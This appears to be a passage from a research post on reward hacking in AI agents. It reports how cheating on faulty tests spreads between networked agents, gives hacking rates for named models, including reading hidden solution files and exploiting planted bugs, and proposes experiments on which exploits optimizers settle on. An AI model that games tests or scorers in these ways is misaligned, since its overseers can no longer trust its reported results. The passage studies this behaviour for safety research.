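Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for agents without one. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent over four rounds, but on the second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it would start.

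### Whether capability makes reachability matter less

A more capable optimizer can find more of the available exploits, so the reward maximum might matter more and the search less. Turner and Tadepalli similarly speculate that more impressive algorithms will be more retargetable. Copying a teammate or reasoning about the scorer can also make an exploit common without thousands of lucky samples.

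Agreement among today's optimizers may be a poor guide to how stronger ones will behave. *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four ways that optimizing a proxy can go wrong and suggests that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power. If so, current optimizers may share an exploit because it is the best one they can all reach, and a stronger optimizer may abandon it.

Greater ability also doesn't remove differences in what models tend to do. In the tests by Roth and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast won about half their games when they didn't hack, but GPT-5.4 hacked in 8.5 percent of its runs and Grok in 28.5 percent. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution, though it used planted bugs in 28 percent of the relevant runs. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times in Vaid's experiments and reported the faulty test every time. Inability to cheat is an unlikely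 reason for this, because the record contained a working method.

None of these models was being trained on the score at the time. Heavy training on it might overcome their tendency not to use the exploit, if they sample the exploit at all. Greater capability probably makes reachability matter less when the obstacle is finding an exploit, but its effect is probably much less reliable when the obstacle is a tendency not to use one.

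### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Retargetability could be measured directly by running several optimizers on two versions of an environment. In the first, honest work earns at most 0.5 and two exploits earn 0.9 and 1.0, with the starting model producing the 0.9 exploit far more often. The second swaps the two exploits' rewards. Each optimizer would run on both versions until its behaviour had been stable for a long time. If an optimizer repeatedly sampled the higher-reward exploit and still settled on the other, that would count against the optimum explanation. If all the optimizers settled on the higher-reward exploit in both versions, and adopted it equally soon whether it started out rare or common, that would count against reachability.

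To separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the starting model, researchers could take four starting models and train copies of each with four optimizers, using one scorer with a known maximum. The models should be pretrained on different data, with at least one using no human data. It would count against the optimum explanation if the exploits at the end of the 16 runs depended on the starting model even though higher-scoring ones were within the budget. If all 16 runs ended with the same exploit, including those from models that almost never produced it at first, the reachability explanation would be harder to defend.

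An easier test could use the hidden files of Roth and colleagues. An experimenter could leave out the version that tells agents where the file is and have them play 100 games at each of the other depths. If agents started using the file equally early at every depth, the difficulty of finding it wouldn't matter, contrary to the reachability explanation. If agents opened the file but kept losing later games without using it, that would count against the optimum explanation.

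A contest between two forecasters would test the explanations on an optimizer that neither had studied. Both would learn how much each exploit earns, but only one would also see samples from the starting model and a description of the search. They would record which exploit they expected early in training and which at the end, as Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions. Reachability would fail if, over many environments, the extra information improved neither the early forecast nor the final one. If the forecaster who knew only the rewards named the final exploit no more accurately than a random pick from the list, the optimum explanation would fail.
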